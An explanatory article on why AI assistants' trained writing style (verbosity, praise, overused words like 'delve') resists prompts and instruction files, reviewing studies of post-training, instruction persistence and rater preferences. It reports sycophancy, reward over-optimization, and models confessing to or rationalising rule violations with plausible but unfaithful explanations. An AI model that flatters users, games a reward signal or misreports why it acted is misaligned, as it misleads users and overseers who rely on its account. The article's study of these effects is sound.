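# Trained writing style in AI assistants, and why prompts and instruction files change it only in part

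## How a model gets its style, and where a user's instructions enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They have a recognisable style. They tend to write long, hedged replies with headings and bullet points, and to compliment the user. The companies that build them can change this style through training, but users can mostly only ask for a different one in writing. Suppose a developer puts "be brief, no praise" into a project file that a coding assistant reads at the start of each session. The first replies are short, but an hour later the assistant is praising questions again and ending its replies with unwanted summaries. Developers often complain about this on forums, and a common explanation is that training created the habit and written instructions can only partly counteract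 it.

### From base model to assistant

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction of the next token. Training adjusts these weights. The first stage, pretraining, takes by far the most computation. The model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers, and the training procedure repeatedly changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as in an exam paper, because its training data contains both kinds of document.

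Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. It picks up whatever the examples have in common, including habits nobody meant to teach, such as ending with an offer of further help. Another AI system often writes the examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail, and part of the models' SFT data consists of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One company's model can pick up the style of another's this way before anyone compares two responses and picks the better one.

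In preference training, a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict people's marks. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need new responses. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO favours the preferred answer in each pair while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference. In both methods, the comparisons record which response was preferred but not why. If judges prefer correct answers, and the correct answers in the data also happen to be longer, training can reward length as well as correctness.

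For the largest models in OpenAI's early RLHF work, Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) The two later stages together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, though the figures leave out part of what post-training requires. So if an assistant's manner comes from post-training, a small share of the computation is enough to produce it.

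Current assistants go through several of these stages, and people often call the whole process "RLHF". Olmo 3's training shows how loosely the term is used. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, some of them already written as instructions and answers. The chat version then went through SFT with about 2.2 million prompts, DPO with about 260,000, and a round of reinforcement learning scored largely by automatic checks. For many of the DPO pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took a large model's response as the better one and a very small model's response as the worse, without any judging. For others, a GPT model acted as judge, so neither kind of pair needed a human rater.

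This matters when someone wants to know which training stage caused a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after post-training and attributes the difference to RLHF, but the comparison covers every post-training stage, not only RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is better suited to this question. It examines 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, including several that went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning, so a researcher can see at which stage a change appears.

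Some of a model's style is also deliberate. The RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* describes character training, which uses the same methods as the rest of post-training but targets how a model responds rather than what it tells people. Anthropic added it with Claude 3. In an interview quoted in the chapter, Anthropic's Amanda Askell said that the model writes questions about a trait, answers them, and then ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. An assistant's irritating warmth could therefore be a side effect of people's ratings or close to what the company intended.

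### What an instruction changes

A user's instructions enter after training, as text in the model's input. This text can be a system prompt (which the developer or operator places before the conversation), the custom instructions in a chat product's settings, or an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in a code repository. For each reply, the surrounding software joins this text and the conversation so far into one long sequence, from which the model computes the next token. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's weights, so if the file is deleted, a new session uses exactly the same model as before the file was written.

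Product features called memory can work the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, automatic memory in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, consists of notes that the software loads when a conversation starts. A correction that a user typed yesterday affects today's responses only if today's input contains some record of it.

Where instructions are placed has some effect on how closely the model follows them. The same documentation calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration". Its content reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt, and strict compliance is not guaranteed. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says instructions in the system prompt itself carry more weight, and recommends putting instructions about tone, response length and formatting there.

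A trained habit and a user's instruction both act through a single computation, which outputs probabilities for the next token, so the instruction can weaken the habit without eliminating it. Training makes "Great question" a likely opening for a huge range of inputs, and an instruction against praise, as part of a particular input, makes that opening less likely there. Suppose praise opens 60% of replies without the instruction and 5% with it. The instruction has removed more than nine-tenths of the praise, but a developer who gets a hundred replies in a day will still see about five compliments and may well conclude that the assistant ignores the instruction file.

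Models also learn to follow instructions through training. A base model won't necessarily treat "be brief" as a command. Ettinger and colleagues tracked this ability stage by stage with IFBench, a test of precise instructions that they had kept out of development. Their 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 29.7 after SFT, 36.3 after DPO and 39.7 after reinforcement learning. A stage can also make a model worse at following instructions. A sibling model that reasons before answering fell from 37 to 34.4 during DPO, then rose to 47.6 with reinforcement learning and to 68.1 in a later version with more of it. Since training helps determine how well a model responds to prompts, "training beats prompting" is a slightly odd slogan.

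### The claim and its premises

In *RLHF trained Claude to be verbose. Here's the proof*, the developer Saulo Linares describes asking a financial assistant built on Claude for the difference between a mutual fund and an exchange-traded fund. It replied with 400 words, bullet points and a disclaimer, although the system prompt had requested none of this. A new prompt demanding concision shortened the replies, but the hedging and paragraph structure stayed. Linares concluded, "I was overriding behavior, not removing it." *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* makes a similar complaint about instruction files, but its rules concern programming types rather than tone.

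These posts are weak evidence for their position. Linares's "proof" is a prompt that asks Claude to act as a reward model and score long and short answers. This shows how Claude grades when asked to, but it doesn't test Anthropic's actual reward models. The concise prompt also did make the replies shorter. But the posts state their position clearly, and it has three premises: that post-training creates the style, that preference judgements are a cause of it, and that an instruction competes with the resulting habit and often fails to override it.

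There is decent evidence that post-training creates the style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained counterparts on matched prompts and found that post-training moved the output away from human writing and towards text that detectors recognise as AI-written. "Creates" may still be too strong, because all 13 models in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), including base models, departed from human style on at least 15 of 24 features. The direction of the effect can also vary. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Llama's em dashes fell from 0.49 per thousand words to zero with post-training, while an OpenAI model used 14.03. The Llama figure is weak evidence, since it rests on four dashes in some eight thousand words, but it is reason enough to be wary of assuming that post-training affects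 every model's style in the same way.

Flattery and length show the role of preference judgements most clearly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* concluded that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is general among RLHF models and that human preferences for sycophantic responses probably drive part of it. Ettinger and colleagues observed that pipelines for preference data often promote overly long responses, and changed their own data to counteract this. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the general failure as over-optimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers become wordier and more confident but no more helpful. A habit could also come from the SFT examples, in which case changing the ratings might not remove it.

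The first two premises do not establish that trained habits persist despite instructions. A habit could come entirely from training and still change in response to a one-sentence instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines a default as the assistant's best guess at what to do when nobody has stated a preference, and lists tone and style among the defaults that should change most easily, even in response to implicit cues. The company acknowledges that its models do not fully match the specification, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended.

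An incident at Anthropic shows that a sentence in a prompt can have large effects, some of them on things it doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy by default, and the company tried to reduce this through training, prompting and product changes. It added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that this line, together with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line four days after releasing it. Anthropic doesn't report how much shorter the replies became, so the case can't settle whether the instruction overcame the model's default wordiness.

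### Three ways to measure strength

When people call instructions "weaker" than training, they may be referring to any of three quantities. The trained default is how the model writes when no instruction addresses the matter. The compliance rate is the share of opportunities on which the model does what an explicit instruction asks. Persistence is how long compliance lasts as a conversation grows. Confusing these leads to bad inferences. For example, if an assistant already leaves praise out of 95% of its replies, a compliance rate of 97% for "no praise" is only two percentage points above the default.

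Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, separated the three. They collected instructions on style and format from real conversations. To exclude those that models tend to satisfy anyway, they had small models carry out 100 tasks without any of these instructions, and kept an instruction only if each judge (also a language model) found that at least 70% of the responses broke it. They gave the surviving instructions to 11 models and scored every reply over 50 turns.

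With a single instruction in the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three instructions, and by 63% when the instructions arrived one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% in the single-instruction setting. A weakness of the design is that the oldest part of a conversation was dropped once it outgrew a model's context window, so by turn 50 some models may no longer have had the instruction in their input. Canaverde and colleagues also ran a mixed setting in which every active instruction lay within the previous 15 turns. Accuracy still fell by 27%, although instructions also accumulated in that setting.

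Trained habits alone don't explain why an instruction fades during a conversation. The weights are the same at turn 50 as at turn one, so a habit strong enough to override the instruction should do so from the start. Whatever changes along the way has to be in the context. When *SEQUOR* replaced the instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, though it then fell faster than before. Training does explain where the model drifts to. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) assigned characters to models and found that over long dialogues, all well within the context window, the models came to behave more like they did with no character assigned.

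It is less certain why the context has this effect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, gives the original instruction less and less weight. That may be only part of the cause. *DIAL* (2026) tested a steering method that does not depend on a distant instruction, because it acts on every token as the model writes it, and the method's effect also weakened over ten turns. The decline may not continue indefinitely, since *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as fluctuation within bounds rather than steady decay.

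Models often fail to follow instructions early in a conversation, before persistence matters. In real coding conversations of up to four turns, *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found about 80% of the non-compliance in the first two turns, partly because conversations that end at turn two have no later turns to fail in. In longer conversations, the failures were concentrated in the last fifth. Developers' own estimates of when failures occur deserve some caution. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) mentions a curve from blogs that shows compliance collapsing between turns 5 and 20, but the curve is an illustrative example.

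### Why the assistant's own explanation does not count

Many developers ask the assistant why it broke a rule. In *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, Claude quoted word for word the three rules it had broken and admitted the violation. The writer inferred that it knew the rules and chose to ignore them. The post also cites a bug report in which Claude wrote that its "default mode always wins because it requires less cognitive effort".

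The first half of that inference describes something real. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) measures how often models "know but violate", meaning that the final proposal stretches or breaks a hard constraint even though a separate check shows that the model can still restate its constraints with at least 80% accuracy. The model has not lost the text of the rule in these cases, but that doesn't show that it chose to break the rule. Reciting a rule on request and following it while writing are different tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

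Cognitive effort is a worse explanation. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for a token that follows a rule as for one that breaks it, and a long reply full of praise takes more computation than a short one without praise. The explanation resembles the excuses people make for their lapses, which are common in pretraining data. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more generally that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that sycophancy can also shape their explanations. A model is quite likely to confess to a lapse when an annoyed user asks it to.

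*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines such confessions across 603 sessions, in which six models guessed which of several answers a teenager had written and then explained their mistakes after being told the answer. Only four of the explanations blamed the text or the set-up. One model opened by thanking the user in 108 of its 114 sessions and mentioned stereotyping, mostly its own, in 68. The paper concludes that these explanations are better understood as a genre of plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. Such explanations may become more reliable, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites several studies in which training for introspection made models' reports about themselves more faithful. Without such evidence for a particular assistant, its account of why it ignored a file is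 another sample of its trained style.

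## The same model before and after post-training

Comparing an assistant with its own base model is a more reliable way to find out what post-training did to its style. The two share their pretraining, so a consistent difference in how they write must come from post-training or from how the researcher set up the comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the base models of their current assistants, so the evidence comes from open models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo.

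### Human, base and post-trained continuations

The most direct comparison comes from *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, by Anand, Singh and colleagues. They took 500 openings by human authors, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short fiction and opinion pieces, nearly all written before ChatGPT. They had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the openings, and kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human author's. Without this limit, the comparison might have mostly measured the assistants' wordiness.

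Their first measure is overlap with a large collection of text from before 2023, mostly web pages, papers, news and forum posts. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears verbatim in the collection. The continuation's overlap density is the average length of these runs, (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N)/N, where N is the number of words and ℓᵢ is the length of the run starting at word i. Text made of common phrasing scores higher than text with unusual word sequences.

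| Genre | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Creative fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |

In every genre, human texts score highest, followed by base models and then post-trained models. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the collection includes some of the test texts' sources, such as the college essay site. A base model could also score well by reciting part of a news article it had memorised, which has little to do with style. The gap between base and post-trained models is smallest for opinion pieces, the genre the collection covers least directly. The overlap scores are therefore suggestive, but the second measure is stronger evidence.

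Anand and colleagues measured style by how often AI-text detectors flagged continuations written by base and post-trained models. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Since machines wrote all of these texts, the detectors evidently respond to something narrower than machine authorship that post-training adds, which is why they could be used to measure style. Pangram and GPTZero were also the most accurate of the seven detectors at telling post-trained text from human text. Only Fast-DetectGPT departed from the pattern, and it had a high rate of false alarms on human writing.

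Asking a chatbot whether a text sounds like AI would not have worked nearly as well. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged short German chat messages, including some they had written. Whatever the wording of the prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

The detector result has an obvious weakness because the two kinds of model received different prompts. The base models got a raw opening, sometimes under a line such as "The following is an academic essay". The post-trained models got a chat message that asked for an essay on a given topic and supplied its first words. The chat request alone could bring out the assistant style. To check this, the researchers gave three pairs of models the same raw prompt. The post-trained model's detection rate was still higher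 than the base model's by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Prompt format therefore explains part of the difference, perhaps a large part for Qwen, but a substantial gap remains in all three pairs. This check is also imperfect, because post-trained models write noticeably worse from raw prompts.

Detectors don't show which features of a text affect their scores, but linguists have reached similar results by counting grammatical features. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which base Llama models also imitated human text better than their instruction-tuned versions did. The tuned models in that study used present participial clauses (as in "making it easier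 to compare") two to five times as often as people do, and up to twice as many nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation").

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* disagrees, concluding that alignment training does not make the style worse. It compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 24 features and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. Its averages make the conclusion hard to accept, because the base versions used the features at about 7 times the human rate and the tuned versions at about 33 times. The rate rose in three of the four pairs. In one of them, OLMo 1B, it went from 8 to 105 times the human rate, partly because the tuned model put headers in nearly every output. With so few pairs and such a wide spread, a real difference could easily miss significance. The rate fell slightly in the fourth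 pair, Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect may not be universal.

The base model doesn't write like a human either. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue human short stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. The base model's continuations were melodramatic. A classifier found conflict in about 47% of their sentences, compared with 20% in the human continuations. After all stages of post-training the figure was 7.5%, which is proportionally further from the human level than the base model's. Style varied from story to story about six times as much in the base model's output as in the human stories, but only about half as much in the final model's. Someone who reads many replies from one assistant may notice this loss of variety as much as any particular phrase.

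### Which stage contributes what

Anand and colleagues also looked for the style inside 11 post-trained models by removing a single direction, which is one pattern in the numbers a model computes as it writes. In most of the models, this made the text plainer, with fewer headings and rhetorical flourishes, but also somewhat less fluent and detailed. In a few, including the final versions of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, it had little effect on the style.

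They then repeated the removal after each training stage in two model families and recorded how far Pangram's detection rate fell. In Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B, removal after SFT lowered the rate by 51 points for college essays, 56 for fiction and 59 for scientific abstracts. After DPO and after the final round of reinforcement learning, removal changed the rate by at most 4 points in these genres. News articles were the exception, with drops of 12 points after SFT, 12 after DPO and 28 after reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that SFT generally accounts for most of the removable signature and that later stages add to it in some genres.

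The pattern differs in Olmo 3, where removal after SFT raised the detection rate in four of the five genres, and the largest drop, 22 points for scientific abstracts, came after DPO. The larger effect for SFT therefore appears in only one model family. The measure is also indirect, because it shows the effect of removal and not how much a text at each stage reads like AI. Pangram still flagged 99% of the finished Tulu model's texts before any removal. The figures fit two explanations. The later stages may have contributed little to this rate, or they may have spread the style so widely through the model that one direction no longer captures it.

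The Olmo stories allow a more direct comparison. Li and colleagues measured how far each model's continuations were from the human ones in style, on a scale where zero means the two sets are indistinguishable. For the *New Yorker* stories, the distance was 0.25 for the base model, 0.41 after SFT, 0.53 after DPO and 0.52 after reinforcement learning. The increase from the base model to SFT was the largest, but the prompt format also changed between those two. The format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, so that increase is better evidence of the effect of training. DPO also reduced variety more than SFT did. When a model continued the same opening five times, the variation among its attempts fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to around 40% after DPO.

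Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found a further hint that the later stages matter. They asked four current models for 20,000 stories, and just over half contained a lighthouse. At least one of 11 stock words, including "lighthouse" and the name "Elias", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. In Olmo 3's training data, these words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. The stock stories make up a larger share of the later data, though most of them are in the SFT data. Even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, so the models did not simply copy the proportions in their data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they did not test this.

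How much each stage changes a model also depends on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two Olmo 3 models trained with the same sequence of methods but different data. The reasoning model, whose SFT examples came from only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during SFT and another 4% during DPO. The chat model, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatic rewards kept 93% on average. These figures measure variety rather than style, but they make it unlikely that the same method is responsible for the change in every model.

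The evidence supports the claim that post-training causes much of the style, but not the narrower claim that RLHF causes it. The main result of Anand and colleagues covers all of post-training, and their stage analysis points mostly to SFT. The preference stage of the Olmo and Tulu models also used DPO, not RLHF.

Human preferences could still be an earlier cause of the style, because SFT examples written by another assistant, such as the GPT-4.1 responses used for Olmo 3, can pass on a style that assistant learned in preference training. An experiment can therefore show that this model picked up the style in SFT, even though the style may have originated elsewhere.

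### The objection that the style is shallow

According to an older argument, post-training changes very little. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while post-training teaches it which format to use with people. On this view, the assistant style is a thin layer that a good prompt should be able to replace.

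Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 queries and checked how highly the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. It was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals. The differences were concentrated near the start of a reply. Two models trained with SFT but without preference training showed a similar pattern, which again counts against RLHF as the sole cause.

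They then tried to replace post-training with a prompt. They gave base models a system prompt and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in total. The sample answers were written in the style of an assistant, with a friendly restatement of the question, numbered points and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version, and the largest Llama 2 averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The smallest Llama 2 averaged 4.33, slightly below the 4.47 of its chat version.

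This is good evidence that a base model can already write like an assistant, but weaker evidence that post-training changes style only slightly. The scores covered qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety, and nobody checked whether readers or detectors could tell the prompted base models from real assistants. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that such results show alignment to be superficial only to a certain degree.

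The token counts also understate the effect of the tokens that did change. At each position, the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far. Once a reply has begun "Thank you for asking! The", any good language model will continue in the same style, so the base model's predictions count as agreement. A few changed tokens at the start can set the tone of the whole reply. The base model's dependence on the preceding text also explains most of the apparent conflict with the detector results. A base model continues an essay in the style of an essay and a chat in the style of an assistant, and post-training makes the assistant's style the default for both.

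"Superficial" can also suggest a change confined to the last steps of a model's computation, but there is recent evidence against that. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. The models contained the information needed to answer both before and after post-training, but post-training changed how their answers used it, and the answers got worse on average. In the two models with a published version for every stage, the change arose during SFT and was in the early layers. The experiment tested how models judge texts, so the findings may not apply to how they write.

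### Whether a style that is easy to add is easy to remove

Even if three examples are enough to make a base model write like an assistant, three examples of another style may not be enough to turn a post-trained model back, because it has had a great deal of training towards one style, whereas the base model had no settled style to begin with.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) comes close to reversing Lin and colleagues' experiment. It gave seven instruction-tuned models up to three examples of human writing in each of five registers, or kinds of text. None of the models produced a human-like distribution of linguistic features. Matching that distribution is a stricter test than a helpfulness score, and base models might have failed it too, so the contrast with Lin and colleagues is not exact. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tried to get more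 varied fiction by showing models all the earlier stories before they wrote another. The stories became less alike, but were still much more similar to each other than to human ones.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, did include base models. Their tasks require a model to adapt to information in the prompt, such as predicting a person's answer to a survey question from some of their other answers. Across 76 comparisons in three model families, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. The same tuning helped more often than it hurt on ordinary tests of ability, so the tuned models had not lost their general ability to learn from examples. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create expectations too strong for the examples to override. They also fine-tuned the base models on a wide range of such tasks instead of on chat,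 and these versions usually adapted at least as well as the base models.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer's *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) provides the best controlled evidence. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. At repeated points during training, they measured which side a model took when the prompt expressed no preference, and whether it could take either side when told to. The results agreed across SFT on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on one. Under SFT, the default moved almost completely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. The ability to follow an instruction for the other side declined more gradually and kept declining with further training.

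The experiment was about values, and prose style may behave differently. But the results show that a strong default and resistance to instructions are separate effects of the same training, and that the default can appear first. This could help explain why a single sentence in a system prompt changes some habits but not others.

In most cases where a model no longer followed an instruction to take the other side, it could no longer identify which of two answers represented that side, so the failures were not mainly refusals. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise the matching answer, which restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and left the default mostly in place. If style works in the same way, a company could keep its assistant's usual manner while making that manner easier for users to change.

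## Overused words: how a slight preference among raters becomes a habit

Assistants overuse certain words, among them "delve", "nuanced" and "underscore". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University tested whether human raters are the cause by comparing models and asking people to rate texts. They first searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason such as a new disease. They kept the 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than people did when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" had risen most, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

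Pretraining data seemed an unlikely source, because the overused words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Post-training seemed more likely, because the base version of Llama 2 predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well, while the chat version predicted ChatGPT's distinctly better than human ones. But some other feature of ChatGPT's prose could have caused that difference.

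Juzek and Ward's first attempt to show that raters like these words failed. They had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with the words and one without, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred. The 607 usable ratings leaned slightly towards the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. Where "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other version. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also thought that requiring ChatGPT to use particular words had made some of the abstracts worse.

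### Counting words before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small Meta model, continue the first half. Both received the same prompt, and each wrote a little over two million words.

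| Word | Base, uses per million | Instruct, uses per million |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Base's rate of 0.6 per million for "nuanced" represents only one or two uses, so the eightyfold figure is imprecise, though the rise itself is not in doubt. "Radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts concerned radar, and Instruct kept to the topic while Base did not. Most of the listed words are not tied to the sample's topics in this way. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

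Besides preference training, Instruct went through instruction tuning (a form of SFT), training to use tools, and safety training, none of which Base had. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause word overuse, so preference training is the most plausible source. This is the weakest step in their argument, because SFT can also pass on another assistant's vocabulary.

Later work from the same group has extended the comparison without closing this gap. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of six model families continue 42,000 abstracts. They scored each word by how much its use grew after pretraining. If H, B and I are the shares of short text windows containing the word in human, base and instruct text, the score is

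min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H).

A word that appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows scores 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The score is the increase from base to instruct minus the increase from human to base, so it discounts overuse that the base model already showed. The top 20 words include "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial", as well as function words such as "to" and "these". Ming and colleagues call the score a "preference shift" but acknowledge that it cannot separate instruction tuning from preference optimisation.

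A companion study, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026), found that the instruct version's vocabulary was closer to human usage overall than the base version's in five of the six model families. But for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alone, the pattern reversed in four families and weakened in the others. Post-training also doesn't account for every overused word, since base models already overused "suggest" about as much as the instruct models did.

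### The rating experiment

Juzek and Ward tested raters in a second experiment because comparing models could not isolate the effect of preference training. They reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any that fell outside 90 to 110 words or contained one of the 21 notorious words, so that "delve" could not skew the result again, which left 8,710. They scored each abstract by adding up how much its words had risen in frequency between Llama Base and Llama Instruct. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest, and they used the 30 pairs that differed most. The two abstracts in each pair covered the same material at nearly the same length, 105 words on average against 104.

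They recruited 400 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and each judged 20 of these pairs. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters preferred the version with more of the words whose use had risen 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 failed the attention checks, which were fake items with an instruction in the middle to click the left button. Another 18 answered too fast to have read the texts, and 11 completed too few items. They say that this rate is in line with earlier crowdsourcing research, and keeping people who click at random would only have pulled the result towards 50%. But they also suggest that hurried raters may use impressive words as a shortcut to judging quality. If so, the checks may have removed some of the people whose behaviour matters most. A company with weaker checks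 could have collected a preference larger or smaller than 52.4%.

The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. A chi-square test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent even though they concern only 30 pairs of texts. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 52.4%, but the reported p-value, below 0.001, is for a comparison with zero rather than with 50%. The reported z-score of 33.2 implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about one and a half standard errors above 50%. If raters had no preference, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight.

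Only 46.6% of ratings favoured the high-scoring version in pairs where it contained "nuanced", the word that had risen most, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, much as "delve" had in the earlier study. This is a general problem for such experiments, because people who rate texts today have already read a great deal of AI writing and may dislike words that the raters who helped train the models once liked.

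### Who the raters were

Juzek and Ward recruited participants in English-using parts of the Global South, such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Recruiting there makes the experiment more like real preference labelling, but the participants earned about $15 an hour, whereas Juzek and Ward note that companies' raters are often underpaid and under time pressure. The experiment had no comparison group from elsewhere, such as the United States, so it cannot show whether people in these countries like the words more than anyone else does.

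One popular theory is that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that Nigerian raters passed it on to ChatGPT. In their first paper, Juzek and Ward checked samples of several varieties of English and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any of them, although most of the samples contained only about a million words.

Scale AI, which supplies raters to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi (2026) used this as a natural experiment in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, comparing the frequencies of word pairs in the models' answers with those in Nigerian and American texts. The two base models were about equally close to each variety of English. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such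 as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to.

That result is suggestive about style in general, but it gives little support to the theory about "delve". The word appeared in 7 of about 224,000 word pairs from the post-trained Llama 2, and in 12 of about 244,000 from Llama 3.1, the model that supposedly had no Nigerian raters. Chooi considers these counts too small to support a conclusion. The wider result is also uncertain, because Chooi inferred, without direct confirmation, that Meta used Scale's Nigerian raters, the two models' SFT data may differ, and the Nigerian and American texts may differ in subject as well as dialect.

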